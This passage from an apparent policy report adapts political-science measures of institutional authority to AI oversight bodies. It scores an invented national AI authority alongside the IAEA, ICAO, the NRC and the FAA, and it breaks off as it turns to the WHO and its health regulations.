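The OECD's *Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* measure independence and powers separately. One component covers independence from government and industry, another covers accountability, and a third covers scope of action, which includes powers. The independence questions cover staff, budget and relations with the executive, and are meant to capture some of what happens in practice. The 2023 survey covered 149 economic regulators in 42 countries (Van Langen, Prieto La Noire and colleagues, 2025,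 *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators*).

The OECD's *Governance of sector regulators* reports that regulators' average independence in OECD countries rose only from 4.11 in 2018 to 4.14 in 2023, on a scale from 0 to 6. Air transport had the lowest average of the five sectors, at 3.70, but that figure describes economic regulation, so it is a poor benchmark for the authorities that certify aircraft as safe.

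### Why the ranks differ

Zürn and colleagues ranked the 33 organizations that appear in both international datasets, using scores for 2010. These eight show the main patterns:

| Organization | International Authority Database | Delegation | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| United Nations | 2 | 19 | 7 |
| IMF | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| World Bank | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | 7 | 21 | 4 |
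| WHO | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| UNESCO | 16 | 26 | 1 |
| Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | 26 | 9 | 3 |

Across all 33 organizations, the rank correlation between the database and the other dataset is 0.50 for delegation and 0.42 for pooling, where 1 would mean an identical order. The measures are related, but not closely enough for one to replace another.

The EU's low rank on pooling is probably due to its rules on membership and treaty change. All EU governments must agree to admit a new member or amend the treaties, and every member must then ratify. A final decision on these matters scores 0.33 × 0.25, or about 0.08, no matter how often the EU decides everyday matters by majority.

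The UN's rank differs largely because the two measures treat sanctions differently. Hooghe and colleagues code whether an organization can punish members that fall behind on their payments. Zürn and colleagues code what it can do to members that break its substantive rules, and the Security Council's powers count heavily in that measure. The IMF and the World Bank also rank higher in Zürn and colleagues' database because it includes the conditions these organizations attach to loans and their checks on whether borrowers meet them.

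Zürn and colleagues do not explain the WHO's ranks, but the coding rules suggest a reason. The WHO's assembly of member states decides by majority vote. A simple majority earns the maximum voting score for pooling, but in the database an assembly with the same rule gets only a third of the available autonomy score. The WHO scores low on delegation because government representatives, rather than staff or independent bodies, make the final decisions.

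The WHO still comes tenth in the database. Zürn and colleagues attribute the FAO's seventh place partly to the expert knowledge it produces, which has no equivalent in the other dataset. The WHO also produces a great deal of data and guidance, which probably helps explain its rank.

The BIS has the widest gap between its ranks in the database and on pooling. According to Zürn and colleagues, it had no authority to make rules in 2010, which helps explain its low rank in the database. Its members are central banks, and Hooghe and colleagues count central bankers as part of a national government. Votes among them can therefore count as pooling, and the bank's third place on pooling implies that they can outvote one another on much of its internal business.

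Dispute settlement is probably a major reason the BIS ranks ninth on delegation. The BIS has a body for settling disputes, while 27 organizations in the dataset had no third-party dispute settlement in 2010. Neither high rank means that the BIS can tell a government how to regulate its banks.

### Choosing a measure

Most questions about AI oversight concern what a body can require of states or companies, and the International Authority Database comes closest to measuring this. Its method needs to be combined with Brown's monitoring items, which describe inspection rights in more detail, and with the indices for domestic regulators, which cover a national institute's independence from its own government. An international voting scale is little use for measuring that independence.

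| Question | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| What can an organization require of its member states? | International Authority Database | Covers 34 organizations and ends in 2013 |
| Can member states outvote one another? | Measure of International Authority, pooling | Mostly concerns internal business |
| How much say do secretariats, courts and other independent bodies have? | Measure of International Authority, delegation | Leaves out inspections and expert knowledge |
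| What inspection rights, money and staff does an organization have? | Brown's metric | Mixes written powers with practice; scores only two organizations |
| How independent is a national regulator by law, with its powers included? | Gilardi's index | Combines independence and powers in one score |
| How independent is a national regulator by law, whatever its powers? | Hanretty and Koop's index | Does not measure powers |
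| How do economic regulators compare on independence and on scope of action? | OECD indicators | Cover five sectors and leave out the United States |

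## Adapting the measure to AI bodies

None of the existing AI bodies described so far would qualify for either international dataset. The International Authority Database excludes the UN's Global Dialogue and the EU AI Office under the same independence rule that excludes the UN's scientific panel. National institutes do not qualify because each belongs to one government, and Zürn and colleagues require at least three member states.

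To score AI oversight bodies, a coder has to relax the entry rules, decide exactly what to score, and rewrite the tests to apply to companies as well as states.

### Why the datasets leave AI bodies out

*International Authority* has different entry rules but reaches the same result. It includes only organizations with their own permanent administration, so it omits regular summits without an independent secretariat, such as the G8. It would omit an informal network of AI institutes for the same reason. It also omits agencies that another organization supervises, such as the European Research Council, which belongs to the EU.

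An organization also had to meet at least four of five practical conditions to enter the sample:

- a physical location or website
- a formal structure with a legislative body, an executive and a bureaucracy
- at least thirty permanent staff
- a written constitution or convention
- a decision-making body that meets at least once a year

The AI Office has more than enough staff, but it is not a separate organization.

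Applying these rules to AI would leave almost nothing to score, though they make sense for a dataset of international organizations. If one organization sets another's powers, scoring both could count the same authority twice. Networks are also hard to code because they often lack clear boundaries and explicit decision rules.

Relaxing them makes the published averages less suitable as benchmarks. Those averages describe independent organizations, most of them with their own treaties, so a UN panel or a network may score below average simply because it is a different kind of body. A fair comparison needs benchmarks coded by the same rules as the AI bodies.

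Loose arrangements can also become organizations. *International Authority* codes the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe only from 1990, when it acquired a ministerial council and a secretariat. An AI network can be coded before it reaches that point, but it scores zero on any function for which it has no written procedure.

### What to score

Many AI offices sit inside a larger body. *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* (Sridhar, 2024) reports that Britain placed its institute under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the United States placed its own under a standards agency. The unit a coder scores could be the office, its parent ministry or the country's whole system for regulating AI. The British system, for example, includes existing regulators that the government asked to apply common AI principles without giving them new powers.

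The measure scores the body that holds the power in law. If a statute gives a power to a ministry but an office exercises it, the row names both. Other regulators' powers belong in a separate row for the whole system. An office that can only refer cases to another authority gets no credit for the penalties that authority might impose.

An AI body has to be compared with a body of the same kind. Comparing one testing institute with an entire aviation system, including its ministry, safety regulator and accident investigators, would exaggerate the difference in authority.

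AI institutes also change their names. *International Authority* uses three criteria to determine whether a successor is a new organization: institutional continuity, membership and the founders' idea of its mission. By analogy, a renamed institute remains the same unit if it keeps its parent body, legal basis and main tasks.

*International Authority* treats authority as something one actor has over another for a particular set of actions. Each row of the sheet therefore names one type of addressee, meaning the actor under the body's authority. A treaty rule that obliges governments to regulate developers has states as its addressees, even though it affects companies. A body with powers over both states and companies needs two rows.

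The row also describes in words, without a score, which addressees and actions the power covers, such as developers of models above a certain size. Work on *International Authority* began in 2005 with a single scale, which was later abandoned partly because it confused the range of subjects an organization dealt with and the depth of its authority. An AI body could similarly have deep authority over five companies and none over the rest.

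The measure counts treaties, statutes, regulations and rules of procedure that are in force. A bill or draft treaty gets its own row, marked as proposed. Memorandums and voluntary agreements appear as notes, but they cannot raise bindingness above 0 unless a court or tribunal can enforce them.

An episode from European history supports this caution. The Luxembourg Compromise of 1966 was an informal understanding that a member government could veto a decision that affected its vital national interest. In 1982 Margaret Thatcher tried to veto a deal on farm prices in order to reduce Britain's budget contribution. The other governments refused to accept the veto, arguing that the interest at stake had to concern the proposal itself. *International Authority* concludes that an informal rule exists only while the participants agree that it does.

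A developer's promise to give an institute early access has a similar weakness. A signed memorandum is better evidence than an unwritten understanding, but access is still voluntary if the developer can withdraw without penalty.

Coders also need a rule for points the legal texts do not cover. If no text gives a body power over companies, bindingness is 0, because a public body normally needs a legal basis to compel anyone. Gaps about the body's independence are harder to interpret. Hanretty and Koop found that regulators whose statutes set no term of office tended to be less independent, but that having no provision on dismissal was compatible with more independence than having an explicit but weak safeguard. So if general public law does not settle the matter, the sheet shows both possible scores.

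Each row records the date the coder read the law, and powers count only from the day they take effect. The coder also has to check whether courts still apply the text. For example, a statute lets the US president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, only for cause. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

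The Court ruled 6–3 that the protection was unconstitutional and overturned a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar commissions probably now serve at the president's pleasure. On the day of the ruling, however, the Court also upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A regulator's score can therefore change with the date and the case law even when its statute stays the same.

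### Which functions to include

The sheet covers agenda setting, rule making, monitoring and enforcement. It reports knowledge generation alongside them because AI institutes mostly test models and publish research.

The adapted measure leaves out norm interpretation because in the international database this mostly means settling disputes between states. Disputes between a national regulator and a company usually go to the ordinary courts, so scoring this function would measure the country's judiciary more than the AI body. The omission puts a proposed AI treaty with a strong tribunal at a disadvantage, so the notes should mention any such tribunal.

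The sheet also leaves out evaluation, which concerns an organization's own procedures. Nearly all organizations in the database score close to zero on it.

The sheet does not produce a total because an average could give the same score to bodies that need different reforms, such as one that can inspect but not punish and one that can punish but not inspect.

### Tests for bindingness

The tests below are an adaptation for AI bodies, not a published instrument, so their scores are illustrative. Zürn and colleagues use three levels for rule making, and the tests apply those levels to every function, rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1.

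| Function | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agenda setting** | Decision makers may ignore the body's proposals, or any one addressee can block them | Decision makers must consider or answer a proposal, but can drop it as easily as the body raised it | Dropping a proposal is harder than raising it, or the body can itself open the formal procedure for making a rule |
| **Rule making** | Advice, guidance or voluntary standards | Rules bind only addressees that ratify or accept them, or let addressees opt out, explain a departure or comply in another way | Rules bind every addressee they cover, without its consent |
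| **Monitoring** | Access only by consent | Addressees must report information, but they prepare it themselves | The body can examine models, records or sites without the addressee's consent |
| **Enforcement** | No penalty, or publicity only | Corrective orders, or suspension of benefits such as funding or voting rights | Fines, bans or sanctions |
| **Knowledge generation** | Nobody has to respond to the findings | Addressees or decision makers must formally consider or answer the findings | A finding has legal effect, and an addressee cannot substitute its own assessment |

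The monitoring score depends on whether an addressee can refuse a particular inspection. A treaty gets a 1 if a member state can't turn inspectors away, even if the state accepted inspections in general by joining, and a 0 if each visit needs fresh permission.

This measure gives credit for knowledge generation only when a report changes what somebody is legally required to do. That is stricter than the database's test, which gives credit for wide circulation, so scores on this function are not comparable with those in the database. Many respected scientific bodies will score 0, which means only that others remain free to disagree with them.

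A three-level scale is easy to apply, but very different powers can get the same score. A small fine and a ban on selling a model both get a 1 for enforcement, and announced and unannounced inspections both get a 1 for monitoring. The notes should therefore record the maximum penalty and any limits on the time, place and depth of inspections.

### Two scales for autonomy

The nine-rank table still applies to international bodies, and autonomy is the rank divided by nine. For an assembly that needs unanimity (rank 1), the sheet also shows the result under the alternative conversion, which sets autonomy to 0.

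AI bodies need three additional rules:

- Consensus counts as unanimity if any member can block a decision by objecting.
- A secretariat head who decides alone gets rank 9, because no state has a vote.
- If a parent organization must approve a decision, the parent's voting rule determines the rank. A panel of independent experts gets no credit for independence on a report that governments have to approve.

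National bodies need another scale because they have no member states to outvote:

| Autonomy | Type of body | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **1/3** | Unit under ministerial direction | A minister can direct its work or its decisions |
| **2/3** | Statutory agency with a removable head | Legislation gives the agency its own powers, but a minister or president can remove its head at will |
| **1** | Regulator with protected tenure and budget | Its leaders can lose office only for cause, and the government cannot cut its income at will |

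If a minister has to approve decisions on one function, the autonomy score for that function falls to 1/3. The approval requirement does not also lower the bindingness score, since that would count the same restriction twice. A right to direct individual decisions also lowers the autonomy score, but general policy instructions do not.

*Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) uses a much finer measure, with 21 indicators in five groups. Many of the indicators would be blank for an AI institute with no detailed statute. The measure also gives a score of 0 to any sector that the government regulates directly, as the German government did with electricity. This is reasonable in an index of independence, but the authority formula multiplies autonomy by bindingness, so a ministry that could fine companies would appear to have no authority over them.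 Starting the autonomy scale at 1/3 avoids this.

Autonomy affects whether a regulator can impose a fine against the government's wishes. Even 1/3 may seem too low to a company, since a fine costs the same whether a minister or an independent regulator imposes it. Readers who want to know only what a company must do can look at bindingness.

The sheet leaves out who appoints the head of an agency, as Hanretty and Koop do. They note that a cabinet with a parliamentary majority may control appointments whether or not parliament makes them, and that appointments by parliament can produce a highly partisan board. They consider the length of board members' terms the most useful single fact about a regulator's independence, which supports using tenure here.

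The top step requires both protected tenure and a protected budget, and many regulators have only protected tenure. RSCAS (2009), a report on a survey of 175 regulators in 88 countries, describes the typical regulator. Its leaders serve renewable five-year terms and can lose office only for reasons unrelated to their decisions, but politicians can control its budget. Such a regulator gets 2/3, the same as an agency whose head a minister can dismiss at will. This is harsh, so the notes should record which protection is missing. Moving the regulator to the top step would raise its score for a fully binding power from 0.82 to 1.

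In the United States, a new AI commission with power to regulate companies would probably score no more than 2/3 after the *Slaughter* ruling, even if Congress wrote protected tenure into its statute.

Neither scale measures independence from the companies a body oversees. Gilardi and Maggetti treat this as a separate part of independence in practice, with indicators such as how often people move between regulator and industry. An institute may be independent of ministers and still depend on developers for access to their models. The sheet captures part of that dependence by scoring a body 0 for monitoring when its access depends on developers' consent.

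### An invented example

Suppose a country creates a Model Safety Authority by statute. A minister can remove its director at will, so its basic autonomy is 2/3. Its addressees are companies that develop models above a certain size. The score for each function is the square root of autonomy multiplied by bindingness.

| Function | Invented legal provision | Autonomy | Bindingness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
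| **Agenda setting** | The minister must answer the authority's proposals within 90 days but may reject them | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| **Rule making** | Developers must follow the authority's standards or explain why not, and the minister must approve each standard | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| **Monitoring** | Developers must report test results and serious incidents | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| **Enforcement** | The authority may fine developers that fail to report | 2/3 | 1 | 0.82 |
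| *Knowledge generation* | The authority publishes its own assessments of models | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Three developers have also signed voluntary agreements to let the authority test their models before release. These agreements go in the notes, and the monitoring score stays at 0.58. A bill before parliament would let the authority examine any covered model without the developer's consent. A separate row for the proposed law would give monitoring a score of 0.82, which replaces 0.58 only when the new power takes effect.

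The authority can also issue guidance without the minister's approval. This guidance scores 0 because it is not binding, so the entry on the sheet remains 0.41, the score for the approved standards.

The authority's 0.82 for enforcement is the highest score in the table and the easiest to misread, because the authority can fine a developer only for failing to report. If a developer submits a complete report about a dangerous model and then releases the model, the authority can do nothing. The description of what each power covers is therefore as important as the score.

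The result also depends on whether the measure scores the authority alone or the country's whole system. Suppose the parent ministry can ban unsafe products under an older consumer law that also covers AI models. That power would not raise the authority's score, but it would appear in a row for the whole system. Someone who looked only at the authority might wrongly conclude that nobody could stop the release of an unsafe model.

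### Why the scores need separate tables

Suppose a treaty organization has the same power to fine, but over states, and its governing board decides by a two-thirds vote. It has rank 5, so its autonomy is 5/9 and its enforcement score is 0.75. The Model Safety Authority scores 0.82. The two autonomy figures measure different things, so the higher score does not mean that the national body has slightly more authority. The treaty organization's 5/9 measures how little control each member state has over the board's decisions, while the Authority's 2/3 measures how far it is protected from its own government.

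Even identical figures would mean different things for international and national bodies. An international board that decides by simple majority, where a state can be outvoted, has an autonomy of 6/9. This equals the 2/3 for a national agency whose head a minister can dismiss.

The scales for national and international bodies also have different minimums. With fully binding powers, a national unit under ministerial direction scores 0.58, while an international assembly that needs unanimity scores 0.33, or 0 under the alternative conversion. Comparing averages between the two groups would make national bodies look stronger partly because their scale starts higher.

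National and international bodies therefore go in separate tables, each with its own benchmarks. An AI institute is compared with a national aviation or financial regulator, and a proposed international AI inspectorate with the IAEA. The bindingness tests allow a limited comparison between the tables, of what each body may do and to whom. For example, readers can compare a body that can inspect companies without their consent with one that needs a state's permission for every visit, but the difference between the two bodies' scores is not meaningful.

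## Benchmarks from nuclear energy and aviation

Neither the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) nor the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is among the 34 organizations scored in the International Authority Database. Zürn and colleagues name 33 of the 34 in a table that compares their ranking with the Measure of International Authority (MIA), and they discuss the other, the International Coffee Organization, in the text. The table omits it because the MIA did not yet cover it. It is not among the 76 organizations listed in *MIA Dataset* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017), but the current release of *International Authority* includes it.

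The data files in that release contain scores for the IAEA and ICAO up to 2019. Hooghe and colleagues place both among the organizations that pool the most authority. ICAO's median pooling score is above 0.60, compared with an average of 0.29 across all organizations and years. No state has a veto at ICAO in any of the six decision areas. ICAO's delegation score is moderate and has barely changed since 1950.

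These scores are a poor guide to what either body can require of a state. ICAO's members have given up their vetoes, but each can still opt out of most standards the others adopt. Brown's metric is a better guide for the IAEA, but it stops in 2007 and leaves out ICAO. The scores below are therefore illustrative and come from applying the adapted sheet to the treaties and statutes.

### What IAEA inspectors may demand

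The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. A state becomes subject to these checks, known as safeguards, through a separate agreement with the agency, not simply by joining it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 obliges all its members except the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to conclude such an agreement, covering all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

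Under the model for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, the state keeps accounts of its material and reports them to the agency. Inspectors check the accounts by counting, measuring and sampling. The secretariat decides when to carry out routine inspections, up to an agreed maximum. It usually gives a day to a week of notice, but may make some visits unannounced. A state can object to a particular inspector but cannot refuse the inspection.

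Bindingness for monitoring is therefore 1. Autonomy is also 1 because no state votes on individual inspections, which gives the IAEA the maximum score. A stricter coder could point out that the agency's Board of Governors controls the Director General and appoints the inspectors. Using the Board's rank instead would lower the score to 0.82.

The maximum score applies only to material that the state has declared, and only at agreed points in its facilities. A government with a secret weapons programme would leave it out of the declaration. Brown recounts how, in 1991, Iraq was found to have run an undeclared nuclear programme alongside its declared one without the agency noticing.

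The agency has two ways to look for undeclared material. The older one is the special inspection, which it can request when a state's information is inadequate. The model agreement provides for access to additional places "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the Board can demand access that it considers essential and urgent. Brown describes special inspections as a right to go anywhere at any time, which is broader than the agreement's wording.

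Special inspections are hard to code because the IAEA Board can demand one, but the inspection also needs the state's agreement. They would score 0.82 if the Board's demand counts as binding, and 0 if the need for agreement counts as a right to refuse. The Board demanded a special inspection in North Korea in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

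The newer instrument is the Additional Protocol, which the agency drew up after the discovery in Iraq. States can choose whether to accept it, but those that do must provide information about their whole nuclear fuel cycle, including imports and exports. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take environmental samples there.

The Additional Protocol does not change the IAEA's monitoring score because the agency already gets the maximum for routine inspections. The protocol belongs in the note on what the power covers. Such changes do affect the score on Brown's monitoring scale. The agency had 1 point in 1958, when states approved each inspector and received the details of a visit in advance. It reached 3 in 1970 with the power to choose the time of inspections and to start special ones. It gained a fourth point in 1995 and a fifth in 1998, the latter for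 both the protocol and a new unit that analysed intelligence and open sources.

### Advisory safety standards

The IAEA has much less authority over nuclear safety. Its Statute allows it to adopt safety standards, and the Board approves the most important ones. The standards bind the agency in its own operations, and they bind states in projects that the agency assists. They are only advice for all other reactors, so the IAEA scores 0 for rule making on safety, even though many governments have copied the standards into national law. An "IAEA for AI" could therefore mean an inspectorate or a publisher of guidance, depending on which of the agency's two roles its designers copy.

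The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 binds the states that ratify it to general principles. These states must report on their reactors for the other members to review, but the convention provides for no inspections or penalties. In 2015 its members turned down a Swiss proposal to add stricter requirements for reactor design and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

### The Board and the Security Council

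The Board has 35 member states with one vote each. It usually seeks consensus, but Brown notes that the Statute allows it to approve the budget by a two-thirds majority and decide everything else by a simple majority. This makes it a governing body of rank 6.

If inspectors report that a state has broken its agreement, *Article XII.C* of the Statute requires the Director General to pass the report to the Board. When the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference of all members can also suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

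The agency's enforcement measures are corrective orders and lost benefits, so it scores 0.5 for bindingness and 0.58 for enforcement. Brown also rates enforcement as the agency's weakest power, at 2 out of 5, but concedes that its authority to end nuclear assistance between members might justify a 4.

The score leaves out economic sanctions because only the Security Council can impose them. The Council would score 0.75 in a row for the whole system, since it is a governing body that decides by qualified majority and its sanctions bind every UN member. Any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions.

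### Iran from June to November 2025

Iran's conduct in 2025 shows that a full score for monitoring guarantees little once a state stops cooperating. On 12 June the Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, after Iran had failed for years to explain traces of nuclear material at undeclared sites. The Board put off the report to the Security Council, as it had after a similar finding against Iran in 2005, so it kept some control over timing even though its duty is written as "shall report".

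Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran responded with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which took effect on 2 July. Inspections now needed the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors within days.

The safeguards agreement does not allow a state to suspend it, and Iran had not left the NPT, so the agency's formal score for monitoring stayed at 1. In practice, however, Iran had begun to require its permission for inspections the agency had a right to carry out, which scores 0 on the sheet.

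Inspectors returned in late August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power reactor. On 9 September the Director General and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume other inspections. By mid-November inspectors had visited several undamaged facilities but none of the three bombed sites. The agency could no longer verify the location of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which is a short technical step from weapons grade. It had estimated this stock at about 441 kilograms just before the attacks.

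UN sanctions on Iran returned in late September through a Security Council procedure, not through the IAEA. Under a 2015 Council resolution, any party to that year's nuclear deal could start a 30-day countdown, after which earlier sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the countdown on 28 August. Because the sanctions would return by default, a permanent member could veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Russia and China rejected the result as legally invalid.

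The sanctions did not restore access. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about the uranium "without delay", and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. The dispute continued into 2026.

The case is an unusual test because two states had bombed the facilities the agency wanted to inspect. Iran could cite the danger to its sites and accused the agency of helping to justify the attack. A state under less pressure might have behaved differently. What happened still fits the agency's authority profile. The agency had the right to inspect and could establish that Iran was denying access, but every serious penalty depended on governments acting outside the agency.

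### How ICAO standards bind states

ICAO sets standards for aircraft, pilots, airports and air traffic control under the Chicago Convention of 1944. According to ICAO, its Assembly of 193 states votes on the budget, considers amendments to the convention and can delegate powers to the Council, which has 36 states. But the convention makes the Council responsible for adopting standards.

Under *Article 90*, a new standard needs a two-thirds vote of the Council. It then takes effect unless a majority of all member states object, usually within three months. States do not have to ratify it. The Council is therefore a governing body of rank 5, and a small group of states can change the rules for everyone.

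*Article 38* lets a state keep its own rule if it finds a standard impracticable or considers a different rule necessary, provided it notifies ICAO of the difference. The sheet gives 0.5 to rules that allow an opt-out, so rule making scores 0.53. However, a state that opts out in favor of a weaker rule can have its aircraft and pilot certificates refused abroad, because *Article 33* obliges other states to recognize them only if the state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's.

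The high seas are an exception. No state's law governs the airspace there, and *Article 12* makes ICAO's rules of the air apply directly, with no right to opt out, so rule making for that airspace scores 0.75. Taking only the highest score would give ICAO 0.75 for all rule making and hide the right to opt out that applies everywhere else.

### Audits, disputes and sanctions in aviation

ICAO has audited states' safety oversight since 1999. The auditors examine a country's aviation authority, including its laws, licensing and inspectors, rather than individual airlines. The Assembly has called the audits mandatory, but the Chicago Convention gives ICAO no right of entry, so each state signs a memorandum accepting them. Under the sheet's rule on memorandums, the audits score 0 for bindingness. Monitoring still scores 0.58 because states have to report differences from the standards and supply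 statistics that the Council requires.

If auditors find an immediate risk that a state has failed to control, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" and publish it if the state does not fix the problem in time. Publication earns no credit on the sheet, but it can have serious consequences. ICAO published a concern about Thailand in June 2015. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a national regulator, downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States.

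The Council also has judicial powers under Article 84 to decide disputes between states about the convention. The parties to a dispute cannot vote, but either side can appeal to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. In May 2025, in a case brought by Australia and the Netherlands, the Council found that Russia had broken the convention when Malaysia Airlines flight 17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014. It was the first dispute that the Council had decided on its merits. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025.

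Penalties are available once a decision is final. If the Council decides that an airline is defying such a decision, *Article 87* obliges every member state to close its airspace to that airline. *Article 88* requires the Assembly to suspend the voting power of a state in default. The airline ban scores 1 for bindingness, and a majority of the Council's members can trigger it, so enforcement scores 0.82.

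ICAO's figure is well above the IAEA's 0.58, which is surprising given ICAO's reputation for consensus. The difference comes from their rules. ICAO can ban an airline only after one state has brought a case against another and any appeal has ended, and it appears never to have banned one. The IAEA can act on its own inspectors' reports and has done so several times, though with weaker penalties.

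### Scores for the IAEA and ICAO

The IAEA scores below cover states without nuclear weapons that have comprehensive safeguards agreements. The ICAO scores cover all its member states.

| Function | Power and legal text | Autonomy | Bindingness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IAEA** | | | | |
| Agenda setting | Director General must send reports of non-compliance to the Board (Statute, Art. XII.C) | 9/9 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
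| Rule making: safeguards | Board approves agreements, which bind states that conclude them (Statute, Arts. III and VI) | 6/9 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Rule making: safety | Board adopts advisory standards (Statute, Art. III) | 6/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring | Secretariat carries out routine inspections (INFCIRC/153) | 9/9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Enforcement | Board orders corrections and cuts off assistance (Statute, Art. XII.C) | 6/9 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
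| *Knowledge generation* | Inspectors' findings of non-compliance go to the Board (Statute, Art. XII.C) | 9/9 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| **ICAO** | | | | |
| Agenda setting | Council must consider the Air Navigation Commission's proposals (Convention, Arts. 54 and 57) | 9/9 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Rule making: national airspace | Council adopts standards, with an opt-out (Convention, Arts. 38 and 90) | 5/9 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
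| Rule making: high seas | Council adopts rules, with no opt-out (Convention, Arts. 12 and 90) | 5/9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Monitoring | States report differences and statistics (Convention, Arts. 38 and 67) | 6/9 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Enforcement | Council can trigger an airspace ban on an airline (Convention, Art. 87) | 6/9 | 1 | 0.82 |
| *Knowledge generation* | Secretariat audits states under memorandums | 9/9 | 0 | 0 |

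Some of these codes are debatable. The Air Navigation Commission consists of technical experts, but states nominate them. A coder who treats them as government representatives would lower ICAO's agenda-setting score to 0.58. The IAEA's scores for agenda setting and knowledge generation both come from Article XII.C, so they are not evidence of two separate strengths.

### The national regulators

Neither organization can order a company to shut down a reactor or stop flying a type of aircraft. Those powers belong to national regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the FAA in the United States. Both act directly on firms, so their authority should be measured on the national scale.

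| Function | NRC (Atomic Energy Act) | FAA (Title 49, US Code) | Bindingness | Score for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Can start making a rule itself (s. 161) | Can start making a rule itself (s. 44701) | 1 | 0.82 |
| Rule making | Sets binding safety rules (s. 161) | Sets binding safety rules (s. 44701) | 1 | 0.82 |
| Monitoring | Inspects licensed activities (s. 161) | Reinspects aircraft and manufacturers at any time (s. 44709) | 1 | 0.82 |
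| Enforcement | Revokes licences and imposes fines (ss. 186 and 234) | Suspends certificates, issues emergency orders and imposes fines (ss. 44709, 46105 and 46301) | 1 | 0.82 |
| *Knowledge generation* | Must make a safety finding before it licenses a plant (s. 182) | Must find a design safe before it certifies it (s. 44704) | 1 | 0.82 |

Every row scores 2/3 for autonomy. Congress has given each agency its own powers, but the president can remove the FAA's administrator. The law still protects NRC commissioners from dismissal without cause, but the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling has probably made that protection unenforceable. President Trump had already dismissed one commissioner in June 2025. The ruling does not change the NRC's score, because Congress sets its budget every year, which already kept the agency from scoring 3/3. The three-step scale is too coarse to show what may be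 the largest loss of independence in the NRC's history.

The rule-making scores apply to ordinary rules. The FAA needs the Transportation Secretary's approval for its most expensive rules, so its score for those rules is 0.58. Since February 2025, an executive order has required the NRC to submit significant rules to the White House for review. If that review counts as a power of approval, the NRC's score for those rules also falls to 0.58.

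The IAEA's monitoring score of 1.00 and the NRC's 0.82 come from different autonomy scales, so they cannot be used to judge which is the stronger inspector. The NRC permanently stations inspectors with unrestricted access at every operating nuclear power plant. No IAEA member has let the agency inspect the safety of its reactors on comparable terms.

### The power to stop a reactor or an aircraft

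Licensing is the basis of both the NRC's and the FAA's authority. A company cannot run a reactor in the United States without an NRC licence. An aircraft design needs a type certificate from the FAA, and each aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness. The company has to satisfy the regulator before it starts, so delay works against the company. Under a system that only punishes violations, the regulator has to discover the danger and act while the product is in use. The sheet has no separate row for licensing but captures it indirectly, through the legal effect of the regulator's safety findings and its power to withdraw permission.

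In March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. No accident had occurred. The plant stayed closed for about two years while its owner replaced managers and retrained staff.

In aviation, several regulators can stop the same aircraft, each within its own jurisdiction. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the type on 11 March 2019, and European regulators followed the next day. The FAA, which had certified the design, waited until 13 March. It allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the flight-control software, but China kept its ban for longer. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another version of the 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that version the next day. It then refused to let Boeing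 increase production of the 737 MAX. ICAO issued none of these orders, because the Chicago Convention gives it no power to ground an aircraft type.

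## Benchmarks from health and finance

The World Health Organization (WHO) makes binding rules much as ICAO does. Its members vote on the rules, which then bind every state that does not object. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gets most of its authority from lending. Three financial standard setters have no legal power over states, yet most governments follow their rules. The comparison with firm-level regulators uses the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks.

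### How health regulations bind states

Article 21 of the WHO Constitution lets the World Health Assembly adopt regulations by simple majority on a few subjects, including the international spread of disease. Each member has one vote. Under Article 22, the regulations bind every member except those that reject them or enter reservations before a deadline. The main example is the International Health Regulations. WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) counts 196 states as parties.

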